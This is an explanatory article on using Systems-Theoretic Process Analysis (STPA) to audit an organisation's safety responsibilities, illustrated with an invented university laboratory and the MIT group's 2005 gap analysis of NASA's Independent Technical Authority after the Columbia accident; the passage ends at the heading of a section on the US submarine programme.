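# Auditing an organisation's safety responsibilities with STPA

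## How STPA describes an organisation and its safety responsibilities

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause serious harm before it does. Engineers mostly use it on machines and software, such as aircraft brakes. It can also cover the organisation around the machine, because it treats managers, regulators and computers alike as controllers that act on a process and need information about the result. Applied to an organisation, STPA works as a kind of audit. The analyst lists what must be true for the whole to be safe, finds out who is responsible for each item, and looks for items that nobody is responsible for, or that several people share without having agreed who does what.

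Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method in the early 2000s. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) tried an early version on an aircraft collision-avoidance device called TCAS II and on Ontario's public water supply, including its managers and government regulators. She judged the TCAS II analysis more complete than an existing fault tree for the same device, though she was assessing her own method. Leveson (2011) set out the theory in a book, *Engineering a Safer World*, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) turned it into a practical handbook. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued a standard for the method, J3307, in March 2025. The method has been used less on organisations than on technical systems, as Leveson acknowledged in 2011, and how reliably different analysts reach the same findings is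 still disputed.

### Safety as a control problem

Older methods of hazard analysis treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a steel tank, the steel corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure. The engineer prevents the accident by using better steel or adding a barrier somewhere along the chain.

That picture suits the tank, but it fits the loss of the Mars Polar Lander badly. In Leveson and Thomas's account, no part of the spacecraft broke. Its legs had sensitive sensors to detect touchdown, and its software shut down the descent engines as soon as the sensors fired. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't include it. The software registered a landing and cut the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

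Leveson built a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to cover such cases as well as the burst tank, and STPA is the procedure based on it. In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system that arises from the way its parts interact, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the parts one at a time. Limits on how the parts behave and interact keep the system safe, and an accident means that something failed to enforce those limits. A broken part can still contribute to an accident, but the analyst must also explain why the controls that should have prevented or contained the breakage did not.

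The theory uses three ideas. The first is the safety constraint, a condition that the whole system must meet to stay out of danger. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and a chemical plant must not release toxic substances. "Safety requirement" means the same thing here and is the more natural phrase for an organisation.

Someone or something has to enforce each constraint, and in any large undertaking the enforcement runs through a hierarchy. A legislature limits what a regulator may do, the regulator limits the company, and the company's management limits the people who design and run the plant. Information about the results should travel back up. The safety control structure consists of these people, bodies and machines, together with the instructions and information that pass between them. In Ontario's water system, as Leveson describes it, the province must set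 up, fund and oversee regulatory bodies, while the local utility chlorinates the water and measures how much chlorine remains. Control can fail in the same few ways at every level: nobody holds the responsibility, the instructions are inadequate, the level below does not carry them out, or information about the result comes back garbled or not at all.

The last idea is the process model, which is what a controller believes about the state of the thing it controls. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current temperature and the target. The manager of an oil refinery needs a much richer one, covering the upkeep of the safety equipment, the training of the workforce and how closely people follow the safety rules. When the model no longer matches the facts, even a competent and well-meaning controller will give bad instructions. Leveson traces the loss of a Milstar satellite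 partly to such a mistake. A typing error on a data tape made the launch vehicle steer incorrectly. Several groups helped test the software, and each believed that another was testing it with the actual tape, but none was.

### A manager as a controller

Leveson takes four conditions for control from control theory: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the process. These apply to people as well as to thermostats. For example, a maintenance manager at a refinery may oversee crews who sometimes weld on pipes that carry flammable gas. The manager's goal is a safety constraint: nobody may weld on a pipe that contains gas. The manager acts on the crews by issuing permits, assigning staff, setting deadlines and stopping jobs, and the crews act on the pipes. The manager observes the work through gas readings, inspection results and the crews' reports, and uses them to form a model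 of the job ("the crew has emptied pipe 12"). The manager then uses this model to decide on the next permit, and the loop repeats.

If feedback stops reaching a manager, the control loop still looks active from above. The manager keeps issuing permits based on the last report, which may be weeks out of date. Leveson argues that operations managers in general may issue unsafe instructions, or safe ones that the operators ignore, and that without feedback channels they will not find out about either.

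Leveson and Thomas count physical design, procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts, culture and self-interest as controls that pass down the loop, as well as orders, and they add that an organisation partly controls behaviour through its incentives. These count as controls because they change what people at the next level do, and they can conflict with the formal instruction. If the maintenance manager writes a rule that crews must stop at the first unexplained gas reading, but also pays a bonus for finishing early, the crews are under two conflicting controls. Culture, which Leveson and Thomas define as the values and assumptions under which people make safety decisions, settles many cases that no rule covers. Self-interest can also settle such cases. Leveson cites one explanation of the 2009 financial crisis, which is that once investment banks became public companies, risk moved to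 shareholders, who had few and weak controls over the people taking it.

This notion of control is so broad that it could cover almost any influence one person has on another, so Leveson and Thomas use purpose and authority to separate control from feedback. A pilot who declares an emergency prompts air traffic control to respond, but the declaration counts as feedback because the pilot does not manage the airspace and cannot give the controllers orders. Leveson and Thomas concede that the distinction is sometimes hard to see, but say that a mistake rarely matters much, because an analyst who labels a control action as feedback will still find the same problem at a later step.

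An arrow in a diagram of the control structure means that a channel exists, not that instructions sent through it are obeyed, and the analyst goes on to examine how that channel might fail. A superior can exercise control by setting objectives and leaving the means open, but still needs to know how things are turning out. Leveson notes that accident reports on the Milstar satellite and two lost Mars spacecraft all listed a poor transition from close oversight to looser management as one factor.

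### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps. (The 2011 book numbers only the last two and treats the rest as groundwork, so the same activity can carry different numbers in different texts.)

In the first step, the people with a stake in the system name the losses they refuse to accept, such as deaths, a destroyed aircraft or a leak of secret information. The analyst then states the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment, and that the operators can do something about. For a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard. Wind direction may affect how many people die, but it is not a hazard because nobody at the plant controls it. Leveson and Thomas advise listing seven or ten hazards at most and never using the word "unsafe" in one, because a hazard should spell out what unsafe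 means. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety requirement, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must maintain minimum separation". Further requirements cover what has to happen if the hazard does arise.

In the second step, the analyst draws a control structure showing the controllers and gives each one responsibilities, so that together the responsibilities cover the safety requirements. The analyst then derives control actions and feedback from the responsibilities. To find the feedback a controller needs, the analyst starts with a responsibility, works out what the controller must correctly believe to meet it, and then works out what information would keep that belief correct. For example, an aircraft's brake computer has to release and reapply the brakes in a skid, so it must detect that the aircraft is skidding, which requires the speed of the wheels.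 The same reasoning applies to a manager, and it is important in audits because it reveals missing information that an organisation chart would not show.

In the third step the analyst takes each control action and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action, and the refinery manager can commit all of them:

1. The controller does not give a control action that safety needs. Gas readings rise during a job and the manager does not stop it.
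2. The controller gives one that creates the hazard. The manager permits welding on a pipe that is in service.
3. The controller gives the right one at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The manager permits welding on a pipe that the crew is emptying, an hour before it is empty.
4. The controller stops too soon or carries on too long. The manager sends the fire watch home while the metal is still hot.

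Leveson and Thomas say that these types are provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook circumstances that belong in them. They therefore insist that every entry state its circumstances, since a permit to weld can be harmless on one pipe and lethal on another. They also insist on considering the worst case, so the analyst lists a dangerous permit even where there is a sprinkler system, because the sprinklers may not work.

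In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. A controller that is a machine may break down. Any controller may follow a bad rule or a bad instruction from another controller, or its process model may be wrong because information was false, late, absent or ignored. Scenarios also cover cases where the controller gives the right instruction but it never takes effect. If a manager was misinformed, the analyst has to find out how. For example, the control panel may have shown that somebody had commanded a valve to close, and the manager took this to mean that the valve was closed. According to Leveson, that confusion was central to major accidents, including Three Mile Island.

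### When the organisation already exists

An auditor of an existing organisation must first find out who does what, whereas an engineer designing a new brake can assign responsibilities from scratch. The step for finding this out is gap analysis, which comes between modelling the control structure and searching for unsafe control actions. Leveson describes it as finding who is responsible for each requirement and identifying the requirements that nobody enforces. She and her colleagues developed it in an audit of a new management structure at NASA. The auditor maps responsibilities from documents where good ones exist, and from interviews elsewhere. For the interviews, Leveson and Thomas recommend promising anonymity and then having several people check the result, since each may know only part of the organisation.

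The same mapping shows overlaps, where two or more controllers are responsible for a requirement without a clear division between them. Leveson takes an example from Leplat, who studied accidents in heavy industry. At an iron and steel plant, a signal told transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When it broke, it went unrepaired because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. Leplat also cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where two parties worked together, although these areas made up a small share of the activity. The figure comes from one industry and the 2011 book reports it second-hand, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in an office or a hospital, but the same confusion over responsibility could arise there.

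Leveson and Thomas point out that sharing a task can be wise, as when any of several operators can abort a dangerous operation without going through a chain of command. Shared control becomes dangerous when the controllers don't coordinate and each makes assumptions about what the others are doing.

To do the mapping, an auditor has to distinguish between safety requirements, responsibilities, control actions and job descriptions, which people often mix up in everyday speech. A safety requirement describes the whole system without saying who must enforce it, such as "nobody may weld on a pipe that contains gas". A responsibility gives a particular controller part of that requirement to enforce. For example, the maintenance manager must make sure that a pipe is empty before work on it starts. A control action is something the controller can do to fulfil the responsibility, such as refusing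 a permit. A job description is a document about a post. It may list safety duties among many others, express them as vague good intentions, or leave out something the holder has done daily for years. Most organisations have job descriptions, but these do not necessarily separate out the safety duties, and Leveson warns that gaps and overlaps can go unnoticed as a result.

### A laboratory with three requirements and four roles

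A small invented example shows the whole procedure. A university laboratory keeps cylinders of toxic gas in a building it shares with offices. A director runs the laboratory. A safety officer serves this laboratory and several others, a facilities manager looks after the building and its ventilation, and a technician carries out the experiments.

The loss to prevent is death or injury to anyone in the building. The hazard is that the air in an occupied room contains the gas above the exposure limit. The auditor derives three safety requirements from the hazard, then reads the documents, interviews the four people and records each person's responsibilities.

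| Safety requirement | Director | Safety officer | Facilities manager | Technician | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No new or altered experiment may use the gas until a competent person has checked its design | Approves experiments | Reviews experiments for chemical hazards | None | None | Overlap: two owners and no agreed division |
| 2. Extraction must keep the laboratory air below the exposure limit whenever a cylinder is open | None | None | Keeps the fans extracting enough air | None | One owner, who receives no reading of the airflow |
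| 3. If the gas passes the limit in any room, everyone in the building must get out before it harms them | None | None | None | None | Gap: no owner |

The director and the safety officer are both responsible for Requirement 1. The director signs the form, trusting that the safety officer has reviewed the design, and the safety officer sees a signed form and considers the matter closed. The unsafe control action is that the director approves an altered experiment whose gas line has no shut-off valve. The loss scenario behind it is a false belief about the other controller, much as with the satellite's data tape. Making only one of them responsible would remove the overlap, but so would dividing the work. The safety officer would review the design and record the result, the director could not approve anything without that record, and the head of department would settle disagreements.

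Requirement 2 would pass an audit that only checked for names, because it has one capable owner, the facilities manager. The auditor finds the fault by working out what the manager would have to know. A contractor services the fans every January, and the manager believes they are working because the service report says so. In April a belt slips. The technician notices that the fume cupboard is clearing more slowly and mentions it to the director, who does not tell the manager. The unsafe control action is that the facilities manager does not close the laboratory when extraction falls below the necessary rate. An airflow sensor with a display in the manager's office would provide the missing feedback, but this would solve the problem only if the manager is allowed to close the laboratory. Leveson and Thomas want authority and accountability assigned along with every responsibility, and a facilities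 manager who needs the director's consent to stop the director's experiments does not have the authority this responsibility requires.

Nobody is assigned requirement 3. A hasty auditor might miss this and write "all staff" in the empty row, because all four job descriptions include a line about promoting a safe working environment. Leveson and Thomas warn against that practice: "If everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is." Gaps like this are why the mapping comes before the search for unsafe control actions. That search examines existing control actions, and a requirement without a controller may have none.

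Suppose the university fills the gap by making the technician on duty responsible for setting off an alarm throughout the building, and the safety officer responsible for holding drills and checking that the offices have emptied. Both assignments add control actions, which the auditor has to take through the third and fourth steps. For example, the technician might sound the alarm too late because the gas detector is slow, in which case the university could buy a faster one. But a faster detector will not help much if the director reprimanded the last technician who emptied the offices for a false alarm. The control that needs changing then is how the director responds to false alarms.

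## NASA's Independent Technical Authority: mapping requirements to roles

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning from orbit in February 2003, killing its seven crew members. During the launch a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit a wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and NASA's managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board named two major causes, one technical and one organisational. To address the organisational cause, it recommended that NASA move decisions about technical safety requirements from the people running the shuttle programme to an independent technical authority.

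NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority, and in 2005 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that included Leveson audited the plan for it, requirement by requirement. The group found that NASA had assigned some duties to nobody and others to two bodies without dividing the work between them.

### Why the investigators wanted a separate authority

Before the accident, the shuttle programme manager was responsible for safety as well as cost and schedule, and had a safety staff of one. Most of NASA's safety engineers worked for its field centres, such as the Johnson Space Center in Houston. The programmes paid the centres for these engineers' services and could decide how much checking to buy. The board objected that the engineers depended for their livelihood on the programmes they were supposed to check.

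One official at Johnson held four safety roles at once, for the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters. He organised a safety review for headquarters before each launch while also advising the programme on safety, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. An auditor who listed the posts without checking who held them would have counted these roles as four separate checks.

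The board also found that no person or office in programme management was responsible for assessing the risks to the shuttle as a whole. Since 2001, Boeing, the contractor that analysed the shuttle's hazards, had looked at only one sub-system at a time. This kind of analysis is poorly suited to dangers that arise between parts of the vehicle, such as foam from the tank hitting the wing. NASA had a hazard report on debris strikes, but the board judged it ineffective as an aid to decisions.

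The board was also troubled by waivers, which are permissions to fly with something that does not meet a requirement. NASA kept a list of critical items on the shuttle, including 4,222 whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of these. More than 36 per cent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

Granting a waiver spares a programme manager a redesign or a delay, so the board wanted someone with no schedule to protect to make the decision. It pointed to the US Navy's submarine programmes, where a programme manager could not relax a safety requirement without approval from the engineers responsible for it. The board concluded that NASA's technical and safety engineers should likewise be responsible for setting, maintaining and waiving technical requirements, and should have a say equal to the programme managers' and independent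 of them.

### Who held the new authority

In May 2004, NASA's heads of engineering and safety were still working out the details of the Independent Technical Authority, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). Under the plan that the MIT group audited, NASA's chief engineer held the authority for the whole agency. One person could not examine every valve and waiver, so the chief engineer delegated much of the work through "warrants", issued to named experts rather than to posts.

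A system technical warrant holder was responsible for the requirements for a particular system. The shuttle had three, one each for the orbiter, the propulsion systems and the ground operations. A discipline technical warrant holder was responsible for the standards in one field of engineering across all of NASA, and advised the system warrant holders in that field. Both kinds of warrant holder had trusted agents, who represented them on boards and committees, screened proposed changes and kept them informed about individual projects.

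Warrant holders did not report to programme managers, and NASA paid for their work from a common pool rather than from programme budgets. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had as much authority as a programme manager. If the two disagreed, they could take the matter to headquarters.

Suppose a supplier delivers orbiter valves that leak slightly more than the specification allows, and the project asks for a waiver. A trusted agent screens the request. The orbiter's warrant holder then consults the discipline warrant holder for that kind of hardware and approves or refuses the waiver. The programme manager can argue the case at headquarters but cannot sign the waiver, however much they want to fly.

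### One hazard and eighteen requirements

NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer, which was to hold the authority, asked for the audit after seeing the MIT group's earlier presentations on safety at the agency, according to the group's later *ESMD Final Report* for NASA's Exploration Systems Mission Directorate. The group began as an STPA analyst would for a machine, by stating the hazard, which was "poor engineering and management decision-making leading to an accident".

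Poor decision-making can't be measured with an instrument, as the level of toxic gas in a room can, and the word "poor" doesn't define the danger any more than "unsafe" would. The MIT group defined it through four general requirements, which it broke into eighteen parts. Leveson lists the parts in her 2011 book, and they are summarised below.

| Requirement | Parts |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety comes first in technical decisions | (a) NASA establishes, implements, enforces and maintains state-of-the-art safety standards that protect astronauts, workers and the public. (b) Cost and schedule do not influence safety-related technical decisions. (c) Decision-makers have correct, complete and current information. (d) The final decision openly considers both safety and the programme's concerns. (e) NASA assesses and improves the way it makes safety decisions. |
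| 2. Eminently qualified experts make the safety-related technical decisions, and the whole workforce can take part | (a) The people, requirements and tools are credible. (b) Authority, responsibility and accountability are clear. (c) A programme acts on such a decision only after the person responsible for that class of decision has approved it. (d) All employees and contractors can contribute. |
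| 3. Engineers carry out safety analyses from the earliest stages of a project to the end of the system's life, and people use them | (a) The analyses are of high quality. (b) Staff have the skill to produce them. (c) Engineers and managers have training in using the results. (d) The work has adequate resources. (e) Results reach the people who need them in time. (f) Engineers update the analyses as the design changes and tests come in. (g) During operations, staff keep hazard logs and evaluate every in-flight anomaly. |
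| 4. People can voice technical concerns and get conflicts resolved | (a) There are channels for raising concerns and procedures for settling them. (b) There are appeals channels for complaints about the decision-making structure itself. |

Many of these come from general principles of safety engineering, and others from the reports on Columbia and on the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The group divided them differently in a conference paper from the same year, *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005). Its third requirement is that technical decision-making be credible, and safety analyses are one part of that. In the book, safety analyses have their own heading, and credibility is a detail under the second requirement.

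An auditor can find a gap in responsibilities only if the requirement has been written down. If nobody had written down that managers need training in using hazard analyses, nobody would have noticed that no one was responsible for that training. Leveson therefore wants the organisation's management, its workforce and any regulator to agree to the requirements before the analysis continues. She doubts that one set could serve every organisation, because the few requirements common to all of them would be too general to be much use.

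### Five roles for one requirement

The group then listed the responsibilities of about twenty people and bodies, from the White House and Congress down to contractors and the engineers on individual projects. For most of them, it also recorded the controls they had, what they needed to know about the process, and the pressures that might affect their work. NASA was defining the authority in detail at the time, so the group could draw on the March 2005 implementation plan and its own knowledge of the agency.

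With the requirements and the responsibilities both written down, the gap analysis is simple to describe:

1. Take one requirement and search every role's responsibilities for anything that would help to enforce it.
2. Write those responsibilities beside the requirement, each with the name of the role.
3. If there are none, or if they leave out a necessary part of the requirement, record a gap.
4. If several roles appear, work out whether their duties fit together or whether two of them have the same duty, and record any overlap.
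5. When every requirement has been through this, ask whether the structure as a whole could enforce them, given the authority and information each role has.

Leveson illustrates the mapping with requirement 1a, on safety standards. The chief engineer was responsible for it, but four other roles had a part.

| Role | Responsibilities that help to meet requirement 1a |
|---|---|
| Chief engineer | Develop, monitor and maintain technical standards and policy |
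| Discipline technical warrant holders | Recommend which standards to develop or update first; lead or take part in developing, adopting and maintaining the preferred standards in their discipline; approve new and updated ones, subject to the chief engineer's approval for the agency; sit on working groups |
| Discipline trusted agents | Represent the discipline warrant holders on standards committees |
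| NASA Technical Standards Program | Coordinate with the warrant holders when creating or updating standards |
| Headquarters Office of Safety and Mission Assurance | Develop and improve general process standards for safety, reliability and quality, including the process for hazard analysis; make sure that policies and procedures for safety and mission assurance are adequate and properly documented |

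Assigning five roles to one requirement is not necessarily a fault. A discipline warrant holder and the chief engineer both approve standards, but they do so in a set order, and the chief engineer makes the final decision. The trusted agents only stand in for the warrant holders. However, NASA's administrator appointed the head of the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance separately from the chief engineer, so neither could overrule the other if they disagreed about a standard. Leveson's list of responsibilities has the administrator settling disputes between the chief engineer and the heads of NASA's mission directorates, but it has no similar entry for disputes with the safety office. The administrator could presumably settle those too, as the superior of both officials.

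The mapping also has a weakness that Leveson does not mention. Requirement 1a requires NASA to establish, implement, enforce and maintain its standards, but nearly everything in the table concerns writing standards and keeping them current, and none of it clearly obliges anyone to make a project comply. The system warrant holders had to see that products met their requirements, and the safety offices at the field centres had to assure compliance, so these roles belong beside requirement 1a too. Leveson may have left them out because the book reproduces only part of the analysis. An auditor using the table as a model would do well to check each verb separately, because a reader who sees five names beside a requirement is unlikely to ask which part each one covers.

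All this describes a plan, and the group warned that its models, which were based on the March document, already needed updating because NASA was changing so fast.

### What nobody owned

The group found several omissions in the plan, including the lack of the appeals channel that requirement 4b specified. NASA called the duty to speak up about a technical danger "technical conscience", and under the plan every channel for doing so ran through the warrant holders. An engineer who thought the orbiter's warrant holder was approving leaky valves too readily would have had to raise the concern with that same warrant holder.

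The chief engineer needed such a channel as much as the engineers did. The chief engineer had delegated the approval of waivers but remained responsible for ensuring that the warrant holders did the job properly. A warrant holder's own reports are a poor way to find out that the warrant holder is too lenient, so in STPA terms the controller lacked feedback. Engineers could also take concerns to NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, a separate body that investigated technical problems. By May 2004 it had handled 49 requests in six months, at least two of them from anonymous informants, Government Executive reported. But its responsibilities in the new structure were technical reviews, system engineering analyses and some accident investigations, and did not include hearing complaints about the authority.

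The plan also named no one to make sure that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions, as requirement 3c demanded. This gap is easy to overlook because the analyses would still exist and the people who produced them would still be competent. It would show only in a meeting, when a manager had the analysis but did not know how to use it.

Responsibility for hazard analysis in general was scattered and ill defined. Before the reform, the safety and mission assurance office at each field centre had done much of this work. NASA was now moving it to the engineers, which Leveson thought right, but the group had trouble working out who would make sure of several things:

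- that hazard analysis got enough people and money
- that engineers extended and updated the analyses as the design developed
- that somebody kept the hazard logs
- that somebody evaluated every anomaly for the danger it might pose.

The finding about hazard logs is hard to reconcile with Leveson's own list of responsibilities, in which an engineering integration office maintains hazard logs during tests and operations. She does not explain how the two fit together. The likely explanation is that the office kept logs, but nobody was accountable for making sure that a project's logs did not lapse.

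The anomalies matter most because of what happened to Columbia. The foam strikes were anomalies, but NASA's problem-reporting database included only the strikes that somebody had formally declared to be in-flight anomalies. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that this hid the full extent of the trend. Managers never properly evaluated the danger. Two years after the accident, the MIT group still could not tell who in the structure NASA had created in response had to ensure such an evaluation.

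The last omission was partial. Under requirement 1e, NASA had to assess and improve its safety decision-making, and the plan assigned the chief engineer to assess the authority periodically. The group thought that periodic reviews were not enough and recommended a standing process for learning from experience and adjusting the authority between reviews. A reasonable person at NASA might have disagreed about how often an organisation needs to correct itself, but the missing appeals channel is harder to dispute.

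### Where two bodies had the same job

The mapping also revealed places where NASA had not separated the authority's work from that of the safety offices. Leveson divides an organisation's risks into basic risks, where one controller does its own job inadequately, and coordination risks, where the decisions of several controllers acting on the same process interact badly. Coordination risks arise when each controller assumes that the other is doing the work, so that nobody does it, or when both act and their instructions conflict or have unintended side effects.

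Safety engineering was at risk of being left undone during the move to the Independent Technical Authority. The field centres' safety offices had always done this work, and the planners expected the new authority to take it over, but the design documents were ambiguous about who would perform many of the functions. During such a change, work can stop without anyone being negligent if the old office drops a task because it believes the task has moved, while the new one waits for a formal handover.

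Responsibility for standards could overlap or be left with no one. The headquarters Office of Safety and Mission Assurance kept some standards, including those for conducting hazard analyses and for designing spacecraft that carry people. Others passed to the technical authority, without a clear line between the two groups. In Leveson's list of responsibilities, the discipline warrant holders own the standards in their fields, expressly including system safety standards, and a standard for hazard analysis could reasonably count as one of those. An engineer about to analyse the leaking valve might then receive two sets of instructions, or find that each body had left the relevant chapter to the other.

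A third piece of work, checking that people followed the plans, had the same problem. Under NASA's policy, the technical authorities would set the technical requirements, and the chief safety and mission assurance officer would assure that programmes complied with them. Leveson also thought that the checking logically belonged with mission assurance. However, the detailed plan did not separate these roles cleanly. That August, NASA's inspector general examined the plans for both functions in a separate report, *Risks Associated with NASA's Plan for Technical Authority* (2005).

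The auditor can find coordination risks by looking in the mapping for requirements where two roles have similar responsibilities. This takes little work once the mapping exists. The mapping does not show whether the people in those roles have already agreed on who does what. Two office heads who talk every morning may manage well with an ambiguous plan, but the arrangement could fail when one of them leaves.

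People may also disagree about responsibilities that a document states clearly. In its next study for NASA, which began in 2006, the MIT group interviewed 44 people and asked those with the time and expertise where each of sixteen responsibilities should lie, such as approving variances from requirements or deciding what counts as an anomaly. Twenty-nine answered, and the *ESMD Final Report* records some disagreement over each one. The answers do not test the 2005 mapping, because NASA was reorganising again by then and the question was where responsibilities should lie, not where they did. But they suggest that an audit based only on documents will understate the confusion over responsibilities.

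### From a responsibility to a list of risks

After the mapping, the group examined how each role might do its job badly. It adapted the four types of unsafe control action to a body that makes decisions, and arrived at four general risks:

1. The authority makes or approves an unsafe decision.
2. The authority blocks a safe decision. Excessive caution would frustrate NASA's missions and erode support for the authority.
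3. The authority takes too long, so that its decisions have less effect and people lose patience with it.
4. The authority makes a good decision, but the decision does not sufficiently affect how engineers design, build or operate the system.

The fourth risk would not be an unsafe control action under Leveson and Thomas's later handbook, where such cases are covered in the loss scenarios. Considering this risk early made sense for an authority whose whole purpose was to influence other people's programmes.

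A responsibility is usually too broad to test against these general risks, so the group first broke it into control actions. The chief engineer was responsible for technical standards and system requirements, and for all changes and waivers to them. The group divided this into actions that included developing and maintaining standards, approving a programme's technical requirements and seeing that the programme met them, approving changes to those requirements, and approving waivers. The group then used the general risks to identify four specific ones for developing and maintaining standards. NASA might have no standard where it needed one, or the standard might be inadequate. A flawed approval process might let pressure for changes weaken the standard over the years. Or the standard might stay the same while the conditions around it changed.

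The chief engineer delegated waivers to the system warrant holders, and Leveson lists three risks in this arrangement. A warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver, or might approve designs without finding out whether they met the safety requirements, until waivers became routine. Reviews might also take so long that the authority became a bottleneck, which would endanger missions and lead engineers to work around the warrant holder.

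The shuttle programme had already shown that waivers could become routine. The other risk, a bottleneck, begins with conscientious behaviour. A warrant holder who spends three months on every leaky valve may make excellent decisions, but by the end of the year the project teams will have found ways to avoid asking, so the delays threaten safety as well as the schedule.

Leveson's list of three risks leaves out the case where the warrant holder refuses a harmless waiver, although the second general risk clearly suggests it. It also leaves out the case where the warrant holder rightly refuses a waiver and headquarters overrules the decision. The group did exclude combinations that made no sense for a particular responsibility or did not affect risk, but the book gives only examples, so the full analysis may have included both cases. Still, the omissions show how much the analysis depends on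 the analyst.

The next task is to ask why a warrant holder would approve an unsafe waiver. Leveson suggests several causes:

- The information about the safety of the waiver is wrong or incomplete.
- The warrant holder has had inadequate training.
- The warrant holder gives in to pressure over cost or schedule.
- Management does not support the warrant holder.
- The warrant holder lacks the time or resources to evaluate the request properly.

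Each of these needs a different remedy, and the independence that the Columbia investigators asked for addresses only some of them. Paying the warrant holder from a separate budget helps against pressure but not against poor information. In Leveson's list of responsibilities, the programme and project managers are responsible for providing the warrant holder with complete and timely data, so much of the evidence about the leaking valve would come from the people who wanted the waiver. The trusted agents gave the warrant holder another source, and a warrant holder who doubted the test results would have to rely on these agents or ask for new tests.

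Leveson did not regard this treatment of causes as complete, and her doctoral student Margaret Stringfellow later developed it further. *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (Stringfellow, 2010) covers a longer set of factors behind accidents, including inadequate assignment of roles, missing or delayed feedback, and optimism about risk when the facts are uncertain.

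### Sorting the risks

Repeating this for every responsibility produced about 250 risks. According to Dulac and colleagues, most appeared important and were hard to dismiss. But NASA was planning an early special assessment of the authority and could not investigate all 250 at once, so the group sorted the risks into three categories.

Immediate concerns were substantial risks that belonged in the coming assessment. Longer-term concerns were also substantial, but they should wait for a later assessment because the danger would grow with time or nobody could judge it yet. The remaining risks were important, but NASA could handle them through standard processes such as inspections.

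How far NASA's staff supported the authority was an immediate concern, and the group wanted NASA to find this out first. The group argued that if engineers and managers did not accept the authority, it could not last and the risk of dangerous decisions would be very high. At NASA's 2005 risk management conference, Sharon Thomas, a technical assistant on the space station programme, told a panel of managers that there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level", because staff at her level might not have had a chance to participate. SpaceNews reported her remark in an article on NASA's reorganisation. It is one employee's opinion and weak evidence about the authority in particular, but it gave some reason to worry.

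Finding successors for the warrant holders was a longer-term concern. In 2005, nobody could know how the first holders would fare, and that would partly determine whether the best engineers wanted the job ten years later.

The three categories rank risks by when and how NASA should examine them, not by probability or the number of deaths that might follow, neither of which the group claimed to have measured. The final list therefore shows what to look into this year, but not which of two immediate concerns is more dangerous. The group also built a computer simulation of the authority to help decide what to measure.

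### A hundred risks against two hundred and fifty

NASA carried out its own risk analysis of the authority at the same time. Its experts interviewed people with a stake in the plan, held meetings to identify and discuss the risks, and listed about a hundred. The MIT group did its analysis without knowing NASA's results, and Leveson reports that the group's 250 or so risks included all of NASA's.

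This is the closest the exercise comes to a controlled comparison, and it favours STPA. Two teams examined the same organisation at the same time by different methods, and neither could copy the other. If the longer list did contain everything on the shorter one, the more formal procedure missed nothing that experienced people had noticed, which is more impressive than the totals. However, the group that developed the method also seems to have judged whether the lists matched, and a broad entry is easy to match. For example, "Inadequate standards are created" could cover a dozen complaints about particular standards.

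Unlike the other team, the MIT group included the NASA administrator, Congress and the White House among its controllers. According to Leveson, this explains a small part of the difference in their findings. The extra risks may be real, since Congress can underfund a safety body, but the chief engineer could do little about them.

It is also unclear why the other risks are missing from NASA's list. NASA's experts may have overlooked them, or may have thought of them and decided they were not worth including, and Leveson says there is no way to tell which. The second is a serious possibility because the two exercises had different aims. NASA wanted to know what to put into the coming assessment, while the MIT group listed everything and only afterwards picked out what belonged in that assessment. The MIT group's 250 risks may therefore be a longlist and NASA's hundred a shortlist, in which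 case it would be fairer to compare NASA's list with the MIT group's immediate concerns alone.

The size of the MIT list also depends on how finely the group divided the work. The group treated developing and maintaining standards as one control action and identified four risks. Had it split them, it might have listed seven or eight without discovering anything new about NASA. Leveson acknowledges that many of the risks for different people were closely related because their responsibilities were. For example, if a warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver and the chief engineer might fail to notice, the list has two entries about the same waiver. There can be good reason to keep both, since they may need different remedies, but having two entries instead of one does not mean the organisation is twice as dangerous.

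The count would be better evidence of the method's value if somebody had mixed the 150 or so additional risks with NASA's hundred and asked people to judge which ones deserved action without knowing where each came from. Another test would be to check which risks materialised. Some of the audit's most useful findings do not depend on the count. NASA could act on the missing appeals channel, for example, however many other risks the audit found.

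The longer list also took more work to produce. In its next NASA study, the MIT group had too little time and money to finish listing every role's responsibilities or to derive a full list of risks from them. The *ESMD Final Report* explains that the group asked experts instead, a process it called "more classic (and less complete)".

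## NASA and the US submarine programme: whether assigned authority lasts

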